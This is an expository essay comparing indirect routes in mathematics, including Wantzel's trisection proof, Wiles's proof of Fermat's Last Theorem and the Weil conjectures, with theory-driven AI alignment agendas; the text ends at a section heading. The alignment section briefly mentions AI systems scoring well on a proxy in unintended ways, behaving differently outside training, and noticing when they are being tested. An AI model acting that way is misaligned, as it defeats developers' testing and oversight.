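# Indirect research routes in mathematics and AI alignment

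## What an indirect research route is

An indirect research route is work on something other than the problem researchers ultimately want to solve, done because they expect it to help solve that problem. Mathematicians have taken such routes for centuries. Some succeeded, such as when Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers, by proving a theorem about elliptic curves. Mathematicians spent decades on others before someone settled the original problem without them. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, now have a similar choice. Some test and repair existing systems, while others build theory that may or may not apply to those systems later. Good routes are hard to tell from bad ones while the work is still going on. Mathematics is a useful source of clues because many of its indirect routes are finished.

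### Trisecting an angle

The Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any given angle into three equal parts using only an unmarked ruler and a compass. Some angles are easy to divide, such as a right angle, because halving the 60° corner of an equilateral triangle gives 30°. Archimedes found a method that works for every angle, but it requires a marked ruler. Nobody found a general method that used only the permitted tools, and Lützen (2009), in *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?*, reports that the vast majority of mathematicians since Pappus, in late antiquity, believed that none existed.

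In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch relays a point from David Richeson's history of the trisection problem. For a long time people "knew" that trisection was impossible, but they had no proof and no notion of what a proof of impossibility would be. Failed constructions could not prove it, because each one rules out only itself and leaves infinitely many others to try.

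Pierre Wantzel, then an engineering student in Paris, published one in 1837. His argument first turns the geometry into algebra by placing the figure on a coordinate grid, with a starting length of 1. Each new point is where two lines, a line and a circle, or two circles cross. Finding where two lines cross means solving two linear equations, which takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. If a circle is involved, the equations are quadratic, and solving them also takes a square root. So every length that ruler and compass can produce can be calculated from 1 using arithmetic and square roots.

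The *degree* of a number is the lowest degree of any polynomial with integer coefficients that has the number as a root. The square root of 2 has degree 2, because it solves x² − 2 = 0 and no linear equation with integer coefficients. At the start of a construction, the numbers that arithmetic can reach are the fractions. After a first square root, say √2, they are the numbers a + b√2, where a and b are fractions, so specifying each one takes two fractions. Each further square root either adds ning new or doubles how many fractions are needed, so that count is always a power of 2. The degree of any number reached must divide the count, so every constructible number has a degree that is a power of 2.

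Math Scholar's *Simple proofs* (2025) completes the argument with school trigonometry. To trisect 60° one must construct an angle of 20°, and with it the length cos 20°. The identity cos 3α = 4 cos³α − 3 cos α, with α = 20° and cos 60° = 1/2, turns into

8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0, where x = cos 20°.

If this cubic factored, one factor would be linear, so the cubic would have a rational root. In lowest terms, the root's numerator would divide 1 and its denominator would divide 8. The only candidates are ±1, ±1/2, ±1/4 and ±1/8, and none of them is a root. The cubic is therefore irreducible, so cos 20° has degree 3, which is not a power of 2. This means no ruler-and-compass construction can trisect 60°, so there is no general method for trisecting angles.

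Two other Greek problems can also be translated into algebra. Doubling the volume of a cube requires the cube root of 2, whose degree of 3 immediately rules out the construction. Squaring the circle was harder. *Galois Theory* (2024) explains that a construction would make √π a root of some polynomial whose degree is a power of 2. Nobody could rule this out until 1882, when Ferdinand Lindemann proved that π is not a root of any polynomial with integer coefficients. Translating squaring the circle into algebra took no extra work, but solving the algebraic problem took another 45 years.

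### The terms

The *target* is the problem one finally wants solved, here finding a general method of trisection or proving that there is none. A *direct attack* works on the target in its original terms, in this case by drawing lines and circles. Wantzel took an *indirect route*, specifically a *bridge*, which translates questions from the target's field into another field with its own tools. Geometry offered no way to survey all constructions at once, but algebra did, because the degree constrains every construction, including those nobody has thought of.

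An indirect route relies on a *connecting theorem*, a proved statement that a result in the other field would settle the target problem, or part of it. In Wantzel's case, the theorem is that every constructible length has a degree that is a power of 2, so a construction is impossible if it requires a length of any other degree. The converse is false, since some numbers of degree 4 are not constructible, and Wantzel admitted that his procedures for identifying them were "in general difficult to use". If cos 20° had turned out to have degree 4, the theorem would have left the question open.

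Solving a special case is different from taking an indirect route. Someone who trisects the right angle learns something about right angles but is still working with lines and circles. Generalising the problem need not bring in new tools either. Suppose the problem is to divide an angle into m equal parts. If m is a power of two, plain geometry is enough, because one can bisect the angle repeatedly. For other values of m, *A Generalization of Wantzel's Theorem* (2015) relies on the algebra that Wantzel had already introduced.

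Unlike a bridge, basic research has no target outside its own subject. Wantzel's proof needed a theorem about symmetric expressions in the roots of an equation, which Edward Waring and Joseph-Louis Lagrange had published around 1770. They were studying equations, so it would have made no sense to judge their progress by how close they were to settling trisection. Progress on a bridge can be judged this way because its builder has named a target, which they may reach late or never.

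A route is *bypassed* when somebody reaches its target without it. A *barrier*, which can rule out direct attacks, is a proof that a whole class of methods cannot settle a given problem. Wantzel's theorem is a barrier for ruler-and-compass constructions, but it does not apply to Archimedes, who used other means.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has its own kind of impossibility result called a *lower bound*, which is a proof that a task needs at least a certain amount of computation. Gasarch writes in his Computational Complexity post that one lower bound reminded him of trisection. In October 2026 OpenAI found a method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices in roughly n^2.25 steps. Gasarch expected either a faster method or no news for a long time, in which case he would start to suspect that 2.25 was optimal. He had not considered that someone might prove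 it optimal. By the end of November OpenAI had done so, by showing that any circuit built from additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. The proof does not cover circuits that operate on individual bits.

### Polya, Weil and Grothendieck

Mathematicians have described this way of working before, though they do not entirely agree about it. In *How to solve it*, a handbook first published in 1945, Polya (2020) defines an "auxiliary problem" as one we consider in the hope that it will help us with another. He compares the direct attack to an insect that keeps flying into a windowpane while the next window is open. His first example is the equation x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0. Setting y = x² gives y² − 13y + 36 = 0, a quadratic with solutions 4 and 9, so x is ±2 or ±3. The solver uses the *result* of the auxiliary problem here, but in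 other cases can use its *method*, as when finding the diagonal of a rectangle helps someone learn how to find the diagonal of a box. Polya calls the rectangle problem a rather lucky choice because its result is useful too.

Polya warns that work on an auxiliary problem takes time away from the original one, and that this time may be lost if the detour fails. He knows no infallible way to find a good auxiliary problem. He accepts choosing one because it looks more accessible or more instructive, because it has some aesthetic appeal, or sometimes only because it is new and we are tired of the original. That last reason describes researchers' motives well, but it is not evidence that the auxiliary problem will help solve the original.

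He prefers auxiliary problems that are equivalent to the original, so that solving either one solves the other. He considers it riskier to work on a less ambitious problem, such as a special case, or a more ambitious one, such as a generalisation, although the more ambitious problem is occasionally easier.

The number theorist André Weil described a more ambitious detour in a letter to his sister, the philosopher Simone Weil, in March 1940. He was then in a military prison in Rouen after a dispute over his service obligations. *A 1940 Letter of André Weil on Analogy in Mathematics* (Weil, 2005) presents the letter in Martin Krieger's translation. It concerns an analogy between whole numbers and polynomials, which both have a theory of divisibility. Whole numbers factor into primes much as polynomials factor into terms of the form x − α, and fractions correspond to quotients of polynomials.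 Bernhard Riemann had used complex numbers to develop a rich theory of functions, but it was too far from arithmetic for number theorists to use directly.

Weil's "bridge" between number theory and Riemann's theory of functions was a third theory, of functions whose coefficients come from a finite number system, such as the remainders on division by a prime. He at once corrected the word to "turntable", because one could go from the middle theory in either direction. Arguments about numbers carried over into it almost word for word, and with patience one could pass between it and Riemann's theory. He compared his work to deciphering a text in three languages with only fragments of each column. One gap was that functions have a "point at infinity", which at first had no counterpart among the primes. When number theorists supplied one, they found simple facts about numbers that nobody had noticed.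 Weil had no theorem connecting the theories, but he believed that results about the middle theory could go back to ordinary numbers if one could formulate them appropriately. He also warned that the intuition behind such connections often leads people astray.

Polya likes exact equivalence best, but Weil thinks an analogy stops being productive once every proof on one side translates into a proof on the other, and is finished when a single theory yields both. They are probably describing different stages of a route. Someone trying to solve one problem wants an exact translation, while someone exploring gets more out of an analogy that is still incomplete.

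Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s, went further. In passages of his memoir *Récoltes et Semailles*, translated in McLarty's *The Rising Sea* (2003), he compares a theorem to a nut. One can crack the shell with a hammer and chisel, or soak the nut for weeks or months until the pressure of a hand is enough to open it. In his second image, the sea advances on a stretch of hard ground so slowly that nothing seems to move, but it eventually surrounds the ground. The water stands for a general theory that goes far beyond the original theorem and makes it easy to prove along the way.

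Grothendieck's image of the rising sea doesn't help with timing. By his own description, nothing seems to happen for most of the process, so an observer cannot tell whether an indirect route is working slowly or will never work. The image also makes his working life look more one-sided than it was. He named Jean-Pierre Serre as a typical user of the hammer and chisel, but McLarty notes that Grothendieck also credited Serre as the origin of most of his own ideas from 1955 to 1970.

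### The alignment problem

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and change those numbers until its outputs score well on examples or with human or automated judges. The score is an imperfect proxy for what the developers want, so a system may earn a high score in a way they would reject, or behave well in training and badly in circumstances that training did not include. *Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It becomes harder as systems grow more capable, because people can check less of their work, and more serious as systems act for longer without supervision.

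The direct attack on alignment is to test a system, find its failures, retrain it and monitor it in use. Some researchers doubt that this will be enough, because a test covers only the situations tested, much as a failed attempt to trisect an angle rules out only the construction tried, and because a capable system may notice that it is being tested. They want theory that covers whole classes of situations, and several have looked for it in other fields. Singular learning theory applies algebraic geometry to the way networks learn, and debate adapts interactive proofs from complexity theory to the oversight of AI. The Alignment Research Center looks for a formal kind of explanation of what a network does. Agent foundations studies idealised agents instead of existing systems. Each of these lines of work is an *agenda*, a sustained programme of alignment research with its own methods and intermediate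 goals. These agendas lack the exact problem statement that Wantzel had. There is no agreed mathematical definition of what a user intends, and a connecting theorem can apply only to the parts of the target that somebody has made precise.

### Four questions for each case

We can compare cases as different as these by asking what the target was in each, what connected the two fields, what the route produced before anyone reached the target, and how someone finally reached it. Even for trisection, the answers are less tidy than the modern proof suggests.

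The goal changed along the way from finding a construction to proving that none exists. The connection to algebra is much older than Wantzel. According to Lützen, René Descartes had claimed by 1637 that every constructible problem reduces to quadratic equations, and he saw that trisection leads to a cubic. He also admitted that this did not explain why trisection is impossible, and relied instead on a geometric argument about the curvature of the circle. Geometers therefore had the translation into algebra for two hundred years without the theorem connecting it to impossibility.

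An early result came from Carl Friedrich Gauss, who in 1801 used the algebra to show how to construct regular polygons whose number of sides is a prime one more than a power of 2, such as 17. He added, without proof, that a regular nine-sided polygon cannot be constructed with ruler and compass. That already implies that some angles cannot be trisected with those tools, because the nine-sided polygon requires an angle of 40°, a third of 120°. Gauss said he omitted the proof for lack of space, but *Can the quadratrix truly square the circle?* (2024) attributes the omission to his low regard for impossibility results.

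Wantzel reached the target through algebra, but his argument had a gap. He inferred that a certain polynomial was irreducible from a property that powers of irreducible polynomials also have. Julius Petersen's 1877 algebra book corrects the argument, though Lützen finds no sign that anyone in the nineteenth century had noticed the error. Some recent proofs are safer from such errors because they have also been written in *Lean*, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

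Hardly anyone noticed the result either, although Wantzel had published it in one of the two leading mathematical journals of the day. Lützen found only one reference to the proof in the nineteenth-century literature on the classical problems, in Petersen's doctoral thesis, which was in Danish. General histories of mathematics began to credit Wantzel only about a century later. Lützen's main explanation is that mathematicians of the time attached little importance to proofs that something cannot be done.

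## Fermat's Last Theorem and the modularity of elliptic curves

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat, a French lawyer and mathematician, wrote in the margin of a book that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. He added that he had a proof, but the margin was too small for it. Mathematicians worked on the equation itself for 350 years and settled it for every exponent up to four million. The proof for all exponents came from a conjecture about elliptic curves that had no known connection with Fermat's equation for its first thirty years.

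### Kummer's regular primes

The theorem only needs to be proved for n = 4, which Fermat settled himself, and for the odd primes, because every n greater than 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime. A solution in sixth powers, for example, is also a solution in cubes, since a⁶ = (a²)³.

In the 1840s the German mathematician Ernst Kummer found an argument that covers many prime exponents p at once. He factored the left side of the equation:

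aᵖ + bᵖ = (a + b)(a + ζb)(a + ζ²b) ⋯ (a + ζᵖ⁻¹b),

where ζ is a complex number other than 1 whose pth power is 1. If several whole numbers have no common factors and their product is a pth power, then each of them is a pth power, because any given prime divides only one of them. Kummer wanted to reason in the same way about the factors above, whose product is cᵖ, and so reach a contradiction. But the reasoning requires that numbers factor into primes in only one way. For numbers built from ζ this fails at some values of p, the first of which is 23.

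Kummer restored unique factorisation by introducing extra factors called "ideal numbers". The argument then shows that each factor is the pth power of an ideal number, but Kummer needed it to be the pth power of an actual number. A quantity called the class number measures how far the ideal numbers go beyond the actual ones, and it equals 1 if factorisation was already unique. If p does not divide the class number, the ideal number is an actual number and the proof works. Primes with this property are called *regular*. As MathPages' *Kummer's Objection* notes, 23 is regular because it does not divide its class number, even though that class number is greater than 1.

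Kummer also found a practical test for regularity using the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in formulas for sums of powers. A prime p is regular exactly when it divides none of the numerators of B₂, B₄, …, Bₚ₋₃. The first primes to fail this test, according to PrimePages' *regular prime*, are 37, 59 and 67.

Kummer's attack was direct because, although he enlarged the number system, he was still working on Fermat's equation, one exponent at a time. The tools he developed turned out to matter more than the result. Riehl, in an exposition of the proof, notes that Kummer developed ideal numbers alongside his work on reciprocity laws, a different problem in number theory, and that Richard Dedekind later recast them as "ideals", which are now basic to algebra. Edwards (1975), in *The background of Kummer's proof of Fermat's last theorem for regular primes*, reports that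 Kummer's theory initially contained a serious flaw that nobody corrected for ten years.

For irregular primes, later mathematicians found further conditions that they could check one prime at a time. *Irregular Primes and Cyclotomic Invariants to Four Million* (Buhler, Crandall and colleagues, 1993) recounts the history of these calculations. Kummer had found the irregular primes below 165 by 1874. In the 1920s and 1930s Harry Vandiver and his graduate students used desk calculators to verify Fermat's claim for exponents below 620. In 1954 he and Derrick and Emma Lehmer reached 2,000 in a few hours on a computer. Buhler and colleagues used the spare time of about a hundred workstations over several months to check every prime below four million. About 61% of those primes are regular, close to the share theory predicts, but in 1993 nobody had proved that there are infinitely many regular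 primes.

None of this came close to a proof for all exponents, just as no number of failed constructions could settle trisection. But the tables had another use. The Lehmers and Vandiver had written in 1954 that their results would add permanently to knowledge of the number systems containing ζ, whatever happened to Fermat's claim. Buhler and colleagues think Kenkichi Iwasawa's later theory of how class numbers behave in towers of such systems proved the Lehmers and Vandiver right. Andrew Wiles trained in Iwasawa's theory, and much of his eventual proof consists of finding substitutes for its methods.

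### Elliptic curves and modular forms

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of a cubic equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, where the cubic on the right has no repeated root, together with a "point at infinity". If A and B are rational numbers, finding all the rational points on the curve is usually hard. It is much easier to count solutions modulo a prime p, which means letting x and y run from 0 to p − 1 and counting the pairs for which both sides of the equation have the same remainder on division by p.

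Take the curve y² + y = x³ − x². Modulo 2, both sides are 0 whether x and y are 0 or 1, so all four pairs are solutions. Adding the point at infinity makes 5 points. A typical curve has roughly p + 1 points modulo p, and number theorists record the difference as

aₚ = p + 1 − Nₚ,

where Nₚ is the number of points. Here a₂ = 2 + 1 − 5 = −2.

Modular forms come from a different part of mathematics. They are functions of a complex number z with a positive imaginary part, and they have an extraordinary amount of symmetry. A modular form f of *weight* 2 and *level* N satisfies

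f((az + b)/(cz + d)) = (cz + d)² f(z)

for all whole numbers a, b, c and d such that ad − bc = 1 and N divides c. One of these symmetries replaces z by z + 1, so f repeats itself and can be written as a series in powers of q = e^(2πiz). The forms that matter here are *cusp forms*, which also shrink to zero at the edges of their domain. These conditions are so demanding that for each level there is only a limited supply of forms, and one can calculate all of them. At weight 2 there are no cusp forms at all below level 11.

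At level 11 there is essentially one. American Institute of Mathematics' *Weight 2, Level 11* gives it as an infinite product:

f = q (1 − q)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q³)² ⋯ × (1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²²)² ⋯

Multiplying out the first few factors gives q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ and so on. The coefficient of q² is −2, the same as a₂ for the curve. The agreement continues at other primes:

| Prime p | Solutions (x, y) modulo p | Nₚ, with the point at infinity | aₚ | Coefficient of qᵖ in f |
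|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 10 | −2 | −2 |
| 13 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

A reader can check the row for 3 by hand. Modulo 3, the left side y² + y takes the values 0, 2 and 0 for y = 0, 1 and 2, and the right side x³ − x² takes the values 0, 0 and 1 for x = 0, 1 and 2. So the equation has two solutions with x = 0, two with x = 1 and none with x = 2.

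The prime 11 is missing because the curve degenerates modulo 11, meaning that it acquires a singular point, where it crosses itself or has a sharp corner. The LMFDB, an online database of curves and modular forms, lists 11 as the only such prime for this curve. For *semistable* curves, which degenerate only in the mildest way, the level of the matching form is the product of the primes at which the curve degenerates.

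### The modularity conjecture

An elliptic curve is *modular* if there is a modular form whose coefficients match its point counts in this way. The modularity conjecture was that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. *Number Theory as Gadfly* (Mazur, 1991) traces it to a problem that Yutaka Taniyama posed at a conference in 1955 and published in Japanese the next year. Taniyama died in 1958, and his colleague Goro Shimura made the conjecture more precise. It became widely known only in 1967, through a paper by André Weil, who had written his letter on analogy in 1940. Weil gave theoretical evidence for the conjecture and linked the level of the form to the primes at which the curve degenerates. *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (Wiles, 1995) notes that Weil's paper included the conjecture as an exercise for the interested reader.

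Shimura and Martin Eichler had already shown how to go from suitable modular forms to elliptic curves, so only the converse remained. In NOVA's television documentary *The Proof* (1997), the number theorist Ken Ribet recalls that mathematicians were incredulous at first but were coming to believe the conjecture by about 1970. They checked it numerically for many curves and built further conjectures on it. Robert Langlands went on to propose a far wider set of conjectures that includes it as a small part.

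In the documentary, Barry Mazur describes the conjecture as a bridge between two worlds and then as a dictionary. The translation helps because modular forms are much easier to list than elliptic curves. If an elliptic curve with certain properties would have to be modular, one can check whether it exists by looking for its form at the right level, because the curve cannot exist without the form.

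### From a Fermat solution to a contradiction

Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5, where a, b and c are non-zero whole numbers without common factors. In the mid-1980s the German mathematician Gerhard Frey proposed looking at the elliptic curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

Yves Hellegouarch had studied such curves earlier, but he did not connect them with modular forms. The right side of the curve's equation is zero at x = 0, aᵖ and −bᵖ. The differences between these roots are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ. The last equals cᵖ because a, b and c are assumed to satisfy Fermat's equation. The *discriminant* of the curve, which is essentially the product of the squared differences, is therefore (abc)²ᵖ, apart from a power of 2. The primes that divide it are the ones at which the curve degenerates.

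A discriminant like this is very unusual, since the exponent of every odd prime in its factorization is a multiple of p. Frey suspected that no modular elliptic curve could have one. He could not get a contradiction directly, because the level of the matching modular form would be the product of all the primes dividing abc. That product could be enormous, and there are many modular forms at large levels.

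Jean-Pierre Serre worked out what was missing, which concerns the points of order p on the curve. To add two points on an elliptic curve, one draws the line through them and uses the third point where it meets the curve, with the point at infinity acting as zero. A point has order p if adding p copies of it gives zero. Counting zero itself, there are p² such points with complex coordinates, and those coordinates are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. The symmetries among these roots permute the points, and one can write each permutation as a two-by-two matrix with entries modulo p. These matrices make up the curve's *Galois representation* modulo p.

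Normally each prime at which the curve degenerates affects this representation. But if the prime's exponent in the discriminant is a multiple of p, the effect disappears in the technical sense that matters here. For Frey's curve this happens at every odd prime, so its representation modulo p looks like that of a curve that degenerates only at 2. Serre conjectured that in such a case there must also be a modular form at the lower level. So if Frey's curve were modular, the conjecture would give a weight 2 cusp form of level 2 whose coefficients agree with the curve's numbers modulo p.

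Ribet proved this in the summer of 1986. He had solved part of the problem and was trying to extend the argument when Mazur told him over a cappuccino that his existing work needed only one addition. The proof also relies on an earlier theorem of Mazur's, which ensures that the representation does not break up into smaller ones. Since there are no weight 2 cusp forms of level 2, Frey's curve cannot be modular. A solution to Fermat's equation would therefore contradict the modularity conjecture.

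Ribet connected the two problems by proving that Fermat's Last Theorem is true if every semistable elliptic curve is modular. The full modularity conjecture is not needed because Frey's curve is semistable. Ribet's result also applies to other equations. Mazur lists variants, such as A·xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ with A a power of 3, 5 or 7, for which the modularity conjecture would rule out non-zero solutions when n is a prime greater than 7 that does not divide A.

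### How Wiles proved modularity

Wiles began work on the conjecture as soon as he heard of Ribet's result. Until then mathematicians had proved modularity for only finitely many types of elliptic curve, where two curves have the same type if they are equivalent over the complex numbers. He needed a method that covered infinitely many types at once.

Wiles compared Galois representations rather than elliptic curves and modular forms directly. The points of order 3 on a curve give matrices modulo 3, those whose order divides 9 give matrices modulo 9, and so on for higher powers of 3. Earlier work implied that a curve is modular if this whole sequence of representations comes from a modular form. He could therefore start with the matrices modulo 3 and try to extend modularity to the higher powers.

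The starting point came from a theorem of Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell. There are 48 invertible two-by-two matrices modulo 3. Treating a matrix and its negative as the same leaves 24, which combine in the same way as the permutations of four objects. That group is *solvable*, meaning that one can build it up in stages from commutative groups, which is also why quartic equations have a formula for their roots. Langlands and Tunnell had shown that representations of this kind come from modular forms, provided they do not break up into smaller ones. At the prime 5 the corresponding group is the permutations of five objects, which is not solvable, so their theorem does not apply. Wiles had spent several months trying to use the prime 2 before he saw that he could begin at 3, which he calls his first real breakthrough.

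Wiles next had to show that modularity modulo 3 carries over to the rest of the sequence. He considered all the extensions of the representation modulo 3 that satisfy certain natural conditions, and compared them with the extensions that come from modular forms. Each collection is described by its own ring, a type of algebraic object. If the two rings are the same, every permitted extension is modular, including the one that belongs to the original curve. In the spring of 1991 Wiles found a test from commutative algebra, the study of such rings, that required comparing only one numerical invariant of each. This reduced the proof to bounding the size of a certain group, a problem that generalises the class number problem Kummer had faced.

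The earlier argument did not cover curves whose representation modulo 3 breaks up. Wiles found a way to handle them in May 1993 while reading a paper by Mazur. For each such curve, he looked for a second curve with the same representation modulo 5 but a better behaved one modulo 3. The earlier argument shows that the second curve is modular, so the shared representation modulo 5 is modular as well. Wiles could then start from that representation and prove that the original curve is modular.

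Wiles announced the proof in Cambridge in June 1993. That autumn, questions from Nick Katz, who was checking the manuscript, led Wiles to a gap in the bound on the group. Wiles had first tried to obtain this bound by adapting Iwasawa theory, but in August 1991 he switched to a method based on a new construction by Matthias Flach. The gap was in his extension of that construction. Richard Taylor, a former student, joined him in January 1994, but neither could repair it. On 19 September 1994, while working out why the method failed, Wiles realised that he could make his earlier Iwasawa approach work instead. Faltings (1995) states explicitly in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles* that their joint paper avoids the gap and does not close it. Wiles had believed for three years that Flach's method was the right one, so even the person who knew the route best misjudged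 which method would work.

Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor later extended the result to all elliptic curves over the rational numbers, in a proof announced in 1999 and published in 2001. In August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. The proof uses modularity for exponents of 17 and above. Kevin Buzzard, who compiled and checked the code, explains in *FLT* (Xena, 2026) that an earlier Lean proof of Kummer's theorem for regular primes covers the smaller exponents.

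### The timing and the odds

For about thirty years after Taniyama posed his problem, work on modularity was basic research, and nobody pursued it to prove Fermat's Last Theorem because nobody knew that it would. The work would have been worth doing anyway. Henri Darmon, in a lecture on Wiles's work, calls modularity a fundamental statement about elliptic curves even without its "seemingly serendipitous" link to Fermat. The case is therefore poor evidence for developing a theory in the hope that it will solve a chosen problem, since most of the work on modularity was done before anyone was using it to pursue Fermat's Last Theorem.

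Wiles's decision is better evidence about when to commit to a route. He had wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem since he was ten, but he put it aside when he became a researcher. In an interview for NOVA's *Solving Fermat*, he explains that the only available techniques were 130 years old and did not seem to get to the root of the problem, so someone could spend years on it and get nowhere. He studied elliptic curves and Iwasawa theory instead. Ribet's theorem changed his mind for two reasons. Proving modularity would now certainly prove Fermat's claim, and even partial results on modularity would be worth having because it was a central question. The second reason answers part of Polya's worry about time lost on detours.

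Bellos (2016), in a popular account of the proof, writes that even with the connecting theorem, there was no suggestion that modularity would be easier to prove than Fermat's Last Theorem. In one respect modularity was clearly harder, because it implies Fermat's claim but is not implied by it. Wiles was taking on a more ambitious problem than the original, which is one of the choices Polya considered risky.

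Most specialists thought a proof was far off. John Coates, who had supervised Wiles's doctorate, told NOVA that he had not expected to see one in his lifetime. Ribet counted himself among the vast majority who thought the conjecture completely inaccessible, and he did not try to prove it. The citation for Wiles's 2016 Abel Prize describes the general opinion in nearly the same words. These accounts all date from after the proof and may exaggerate how hopeless things had looked, but they fit what people did at the time. Wiles says that for the first several years he had no fear of competition, because he did not think anyone had a real idea of how to proceed.

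Mazur's article predates the proof. It grew out of a talk in May 1989, almost three years after Wiles had secretly started work. In a footnote, Mazur guesses that the tools might come from differential geometry, partial differential equations, representation theory, algebraic geometry and perhaps physics. Representation theory was a good guess, since it includes the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, and the proof uses algebraic geometry throughout. He does not mention commutative algebra, which gave Wiles what he later called the turning point, or the theory of how Galois representations extend, which Mazur himself had been developing.

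Specialists had good reasons to believe that the conjecture was true and important, but they could infer little from these about how long a proof would take. The proof came eight years after Ribet's theorem. Wiles believed that he was on the right track, but he told NOVA that the methods he needed might not have been invented for another hundred years.

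## The Weil conjectures and Grothendieck's unfinished plan

The Weil conjectures concern the number of solutions that equations have in finite number systems. Alexander Grothendieck and his colleagues spent years building a theory to prove them, and Grothendieck had planned the last step. In 1974 his former student Pierre Deligne completed the proof using most of that theory but a different last step.

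### The Riemann hypothesis for numbers and for curves

The conjectures grew out of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ⋯

This sum converges when the real part of s is greater than 1, and Riemann extended the function to every complex number except s = 1. Leonhard Euler had shown that the sum equals the product of 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ) over all primes p, so the function contains information about how the primes are distributed. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Equivalently, the number of primes up to x differs from the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x, a smooth estimate, by at most a constant times √x log x. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the hypothesis in Lean in November 2026. Rubinstein (2026) checked the proof independently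 in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

The analogue for curves uses a finite field, a finite number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The remainders modulo a prime form such a field, and there is essentially one field with q elements for each prime power q. If a smooth curve has N points over this field, including any at infinity, the analogue states that

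|N − (q + 1)| ≤ 2g√q.

Here g is the *genus*. The points of a curve over the complex numbers form a surface, and the genus is the number of holes in it. Elliptic curves have genus 1.

The curve y² = x³ + x has 4 points over the field of 5 elements. For x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the right side is 0, 2, 0, 0 and 3. The only squares modulo 5 are 0, 1 and 4, so x = 0, 2 and 3 give one point each and the other values give none. The fourth point is the point at infinity. The bound allows any count within 2√5 of 6, or from about 1.5 to 10.5.

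To see the connection with Riemann's hypothesis, let Nₙ be the number of points over the field with qⁿ elements. The curve's zeta function combines all these counts:

Z(t) = exp(N₁t + N₂t²/2 + N₃t³/3 + ⋯).

For the example, it equals (1 − 2t + 5t²)/((1 − t)(1 − 5t)). The numerator factors as (1 − αt)(1 − βt), where α = 1 + 2i and β = 1 − 2i, and this gives

Nₙ = 5ⁿ + 1 − αⁿ − βⁿ.

The formula gives 4 points over the field of 5 elements and 32 over the field of 25. Both α and β have absolute value √5, so with t = 5⁻ˢ, every zero of the function has real part 1/2. A curve of genus g has 2g such numbers, each of absolute value √q, which gives the bound 2g√q.

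Helmut Hasse proved the bound for elliptic curves in the 1930s, and André Weil proved it for all curves in the 1940s. As *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, Weil worked on the surface C × C, whose points are pairs of points on the curve C. The *Frobenius map* F raises each coordinate of a point to the qth power. It fixes a point exactly when the coordinates lie in the field with q elements, so N is the number of times the graph of F, consisting of the pairs (P, F(P)), meets the diagonal, consisting of the pairs (P, P). A general inequality about how curves on a surface intersect then gives

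2g·m² + 2(q + 1 − N)·mn + 2gq·n² ≥ 0

for all whole numbers m and n. A quadratic that is never negative cannot have a positive discriminant, so (q + 1 − N)² ≤ 4g²q, which is the bound. Weil had to build much of the necessary geometry himself. Later mathematicians simplified the proof once general theorems about surfaces were available.

### Weil's conjectures of 1949

In 1949 Weil proposed that similar statements hold in every dimension. They apply to smooth projective varieties, which are sets of solutions to polynomial equations that have no singular points and include the points at infinity. For a variety of dimension d, he conjectured that

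Z(t) = (P₁P₃P₅ ⋯)/(P₀P₂P₄ ⋯),

where the P's are polynomials in t numbered from 0 to 2d. He also expected a symmetry between the values of Z at t and at 1/(qᵈt). The analogue of the Riemann hypothesis is that when Pᵢ is factored into terms of the form 1 − αt, every α has absolute value q^(i/2).

Weil's remaining conjecture concerns varieties that come from equations with whole-number coefficients. The complex solutions of these equations form a geometric shape, and Weil predicted that the degree of Pᵢ is the shape's ith *Betti number*, which roughly counts its i-dimensional holes. According to Merikoski (2020), perhaps the deepest insight in the conjectures is that the geometry of the complex points should affect the number of points modulo p.

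Topology suggested why this might be true. *Cohomology* assigns to a shape a series of vector spaces H⁰, H¹, H², …, whose dimensions are the Betti numbers. A map from the shape to itself acts on each space as a matrix. Solomon Lefschetz had shown that alternately adding and subtracting the traces of these matrices counts the map's fixed points. The points of a variety over a finite field are the fixed points of Frobenius, so a similar theory for these varieties would count them. The complex points of an elliptic curve form a torus, with Betti numbers 1, 2 and 1. In the example above, Frobenius should act on H⁰ as 1, on H¹ with eigenvalues 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i, and on H² as 5. The alternating sum of the traces is 1 − 2 + 5 = 4, the right number of points.

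No such theory existed in 1949. Ordinary cohomology depends on which points are close together, and a finite field has no useful notion of closeness.

### Étale cohomology

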